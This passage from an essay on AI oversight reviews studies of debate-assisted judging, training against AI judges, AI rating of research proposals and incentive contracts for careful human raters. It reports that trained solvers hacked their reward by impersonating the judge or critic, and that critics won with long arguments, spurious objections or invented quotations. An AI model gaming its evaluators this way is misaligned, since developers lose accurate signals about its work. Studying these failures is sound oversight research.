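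Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people as well as with models. Judges chose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In a comparison group, a single adviser argued for one of the statements, sometimes the false one.

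| Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people with weighted votes, debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The first row matters most for the value of ratings. People who are right 41% of the time have a negative J, so collecting more of their ratings makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. At 58%, J is positive and more ratings help, though a developer would still need about 43 of them to replace each rating from a perfect judge. This evidence is thin because the percentages fit a group of 92 people, and at that size 58% is within ordinary sampling error of 50%. The starting accuracy was low partly because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic.

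Larger panels of AI judges brought no significant gain. When identical judges discussed a case, those in the minority changed their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In mixed panels the pattern reversed, which is another reason to use different kinds of evaluators.

### Training on the assisted signal

A judge may do well on stored answers and still fail once a policy learns to exploit it, so training a model on the assisted ratings is the better test. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this with competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes that accepted its answer. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic,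 rewarded by the share of votes that rejected the answer. Neither version used the correct answers in training.

| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The solver began slightly below the judge's accuracy of about 67%, so even the unassisted ratings improved it at first. Adding a critic closed 45% of the gap that remained between this result and training on correct answers. After the peak, with the judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solver's outputs impersonated the judge or the critic, for example by adding comments on how convincing the solution was. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training,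 so this stability may matter more than the extra two points of accuracy.

Part of the reduction in reward hacking under debate could come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Since reward hacking grows with optimisation, it would be fairer to compare both models at the same distance from the starting model.

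The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Telling the critic to be honest had no lasting effect. A critic told to confirm correct solutions rarely did so by the end, because it was rewarded for rejections. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will hack the judge unless developers restrict it. They also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

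When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by making it answer briefly without reasoning first, the critic began to bluff by inventing quotations and misreadings. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, further argument did not help, so its value may depend on how weak the judge is or appear only in training.

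Two less demanding kinds of help failed. Dividing solutions into short numbered steps for the judge led to a lower peak in performance and a faster decline, perhaps because the format diverted effort from the mathematics. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster reward hacking than showing one, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. The second result is preliminary, but it is a reason for caution about preference data, most of which relies on such comparisons.

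### AI raters without an answer key

Many of the judgements developers most need don't have right answers as mathematics does. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussing the scores and dropping labels the researchers were unsure of raised their agreement from 53% to 68%. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five left 92 pairs, with estimated human agreement of 77%.

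The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. But in *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts' results at designing and interpreting experiments with less than half the computing time. Models seem to be getting better at doing research without becoming equally good at judging research proposals.

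If errors were independent, matching one rating from a perfect rater would take about 3.4 ratings from a researcher, who is right 77% of the time, or 25 from the model, which is right 60% of the time. One researcher's rating would be worth about seven from the model. That ratio stays the same if some of the labels are wrong, provided those mistakes are unrelated to either rater's, because they shrink both raters' margins over chance in the same proportion. A majority vote of 13 independent model judgements would also be right 77% of the time. At less than a cent per judgement, the model would still be much cheaper.

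The calculation fails if the errors are shared. A model that misjudges a pair will probably misjudge it again, so 13 votes from one model may give no more information than one. Different models share errors too, so even a very large panel may be only about as accurate as three independent judges, whose majority vote is right about 65% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time.

The results show signs of such a shared error. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues suspect that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it, a mistake that more votes would repeat.

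The 60% figure is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. At 70%, it would take about six of the model's ratings to match one perfect rating, and at 50% no number would be enough. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model used little computing and no web search. Both may do better with more time, so the test does not yet show how well either can rate proposals at best.

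### Paying raters to be careful

Human raters are agents too, because reading closely takes effort and the developer sees only their answers. Two papers apply Holmström's model to them. In both, a careful rater answers according to genuine preferences, a careless one picks either answer with equal probability, and the rater chooses how often to be careful.

In Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, the company mixes in n golden questions, whose answers it uses to estimate the rater's care, and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a test. They prove that the variance of the test result, which here is close to the chance that a properly careful rater fails by bad luck, falls only in proportion to

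1/√(n log n)

The failure rate falls slowly, by a factor of about 14 when the number of golden questions goes from 100 to 10,000. If raters could only be fully careful or fully careless, the company could set the pass mark halfway between the two, and mistakes would fall exponentially with n.

The difference arises because a real rater can ease off slightly. If the pass mark is far below the level of care the company wants, she can do so with little risk of failing. When the mark is z standard errors below that level, a small drop in care raises her chance of failing in proportion to √n × φ(z), where φ is the height of the bell curve. For the bonus to keep her at the level the company wants, this product must stay constant as n grows, so φ(z) must shrink like 1/√n. A careful rater's chance of failing is roughly φ(z)/z, and z grows like √(log n), which gives the formula.

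A pass-or-fail bonus is also the wrong form of contract in this case. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, measure how far the company's payoff falls short of what it could earn if it saw the rater's care directly. With a pass-or-fail bonus, the shortfall is of order 1/√(nI log n), where n is the number of questions and I is the information in each. With a bonus that rises linearly with the average score, it is of order 1/(nI), and no contract can improve on that rate. Li and Yang found that pass-or-fail grades lose little, but in their example the agent either works or shirks.

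A question reveals more about whether a rater is careful when more careful people agree on its answer. Suppose a rater is careful 90% of the time. In the papers' model, one question on which 95% of careful people agree reveals as much about her care as 57 questions on which 60% agree. Liu, Cai and colleagues therefore recommend golden questions with nearly certain answers. They also recommend making them look like ordinary questions, for the same reason that random audits must be unpredictable. In an experiment on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, golden questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people which answer to give.

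Many preference questions have no certain answer. If careful people split 70–30, a careful rater agrees with a careful expert only 58% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from random guessing. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether raters are consistent with themselves instead of whether they agree with experts.

Neither check detects a shared bias. A diligent rater who mistakes fluent prose for accurate prose will still be consistent and will pass golden questions on which the better answer is obvious. A lazy rater who always picks the longer answer will also be consistent, and will pass unless some golden questions have a short answer that is clearly better. Paying for care brings raters closer to their best judgement, but improving that judgement requires critiques or debate.

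### A test of whether help keeps pace

The evidence on more capable models is mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in their most capable pairings. They also cite a study of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate succeeded most often in that study, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

A direct test would train a series of increasingly capable models, each with a critic from the same generation, while keeping the human raters and their time fixed. The tasks would have exact answers hidden from the raters and the models. For each generation, the experimenters would train one model on unassisted ratings, one on assisted ratings and one on verdicts based on the exact answers, and would continue training well past the point where reward stops rising.

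Assistance keeps pace with stronger models if J, measured on the trained model's own answers, does not fall from one generation to the next, and if assisted training still closes at least the same share of the gap between unassisted ratings and exact verdicts. The 45% that Kenton and colleagues report is a single measurement of that share, with a model as the judge. If the share shrinks while the judge's approval keeps rising, the stronger models are using their extra ability to persuade the raters.
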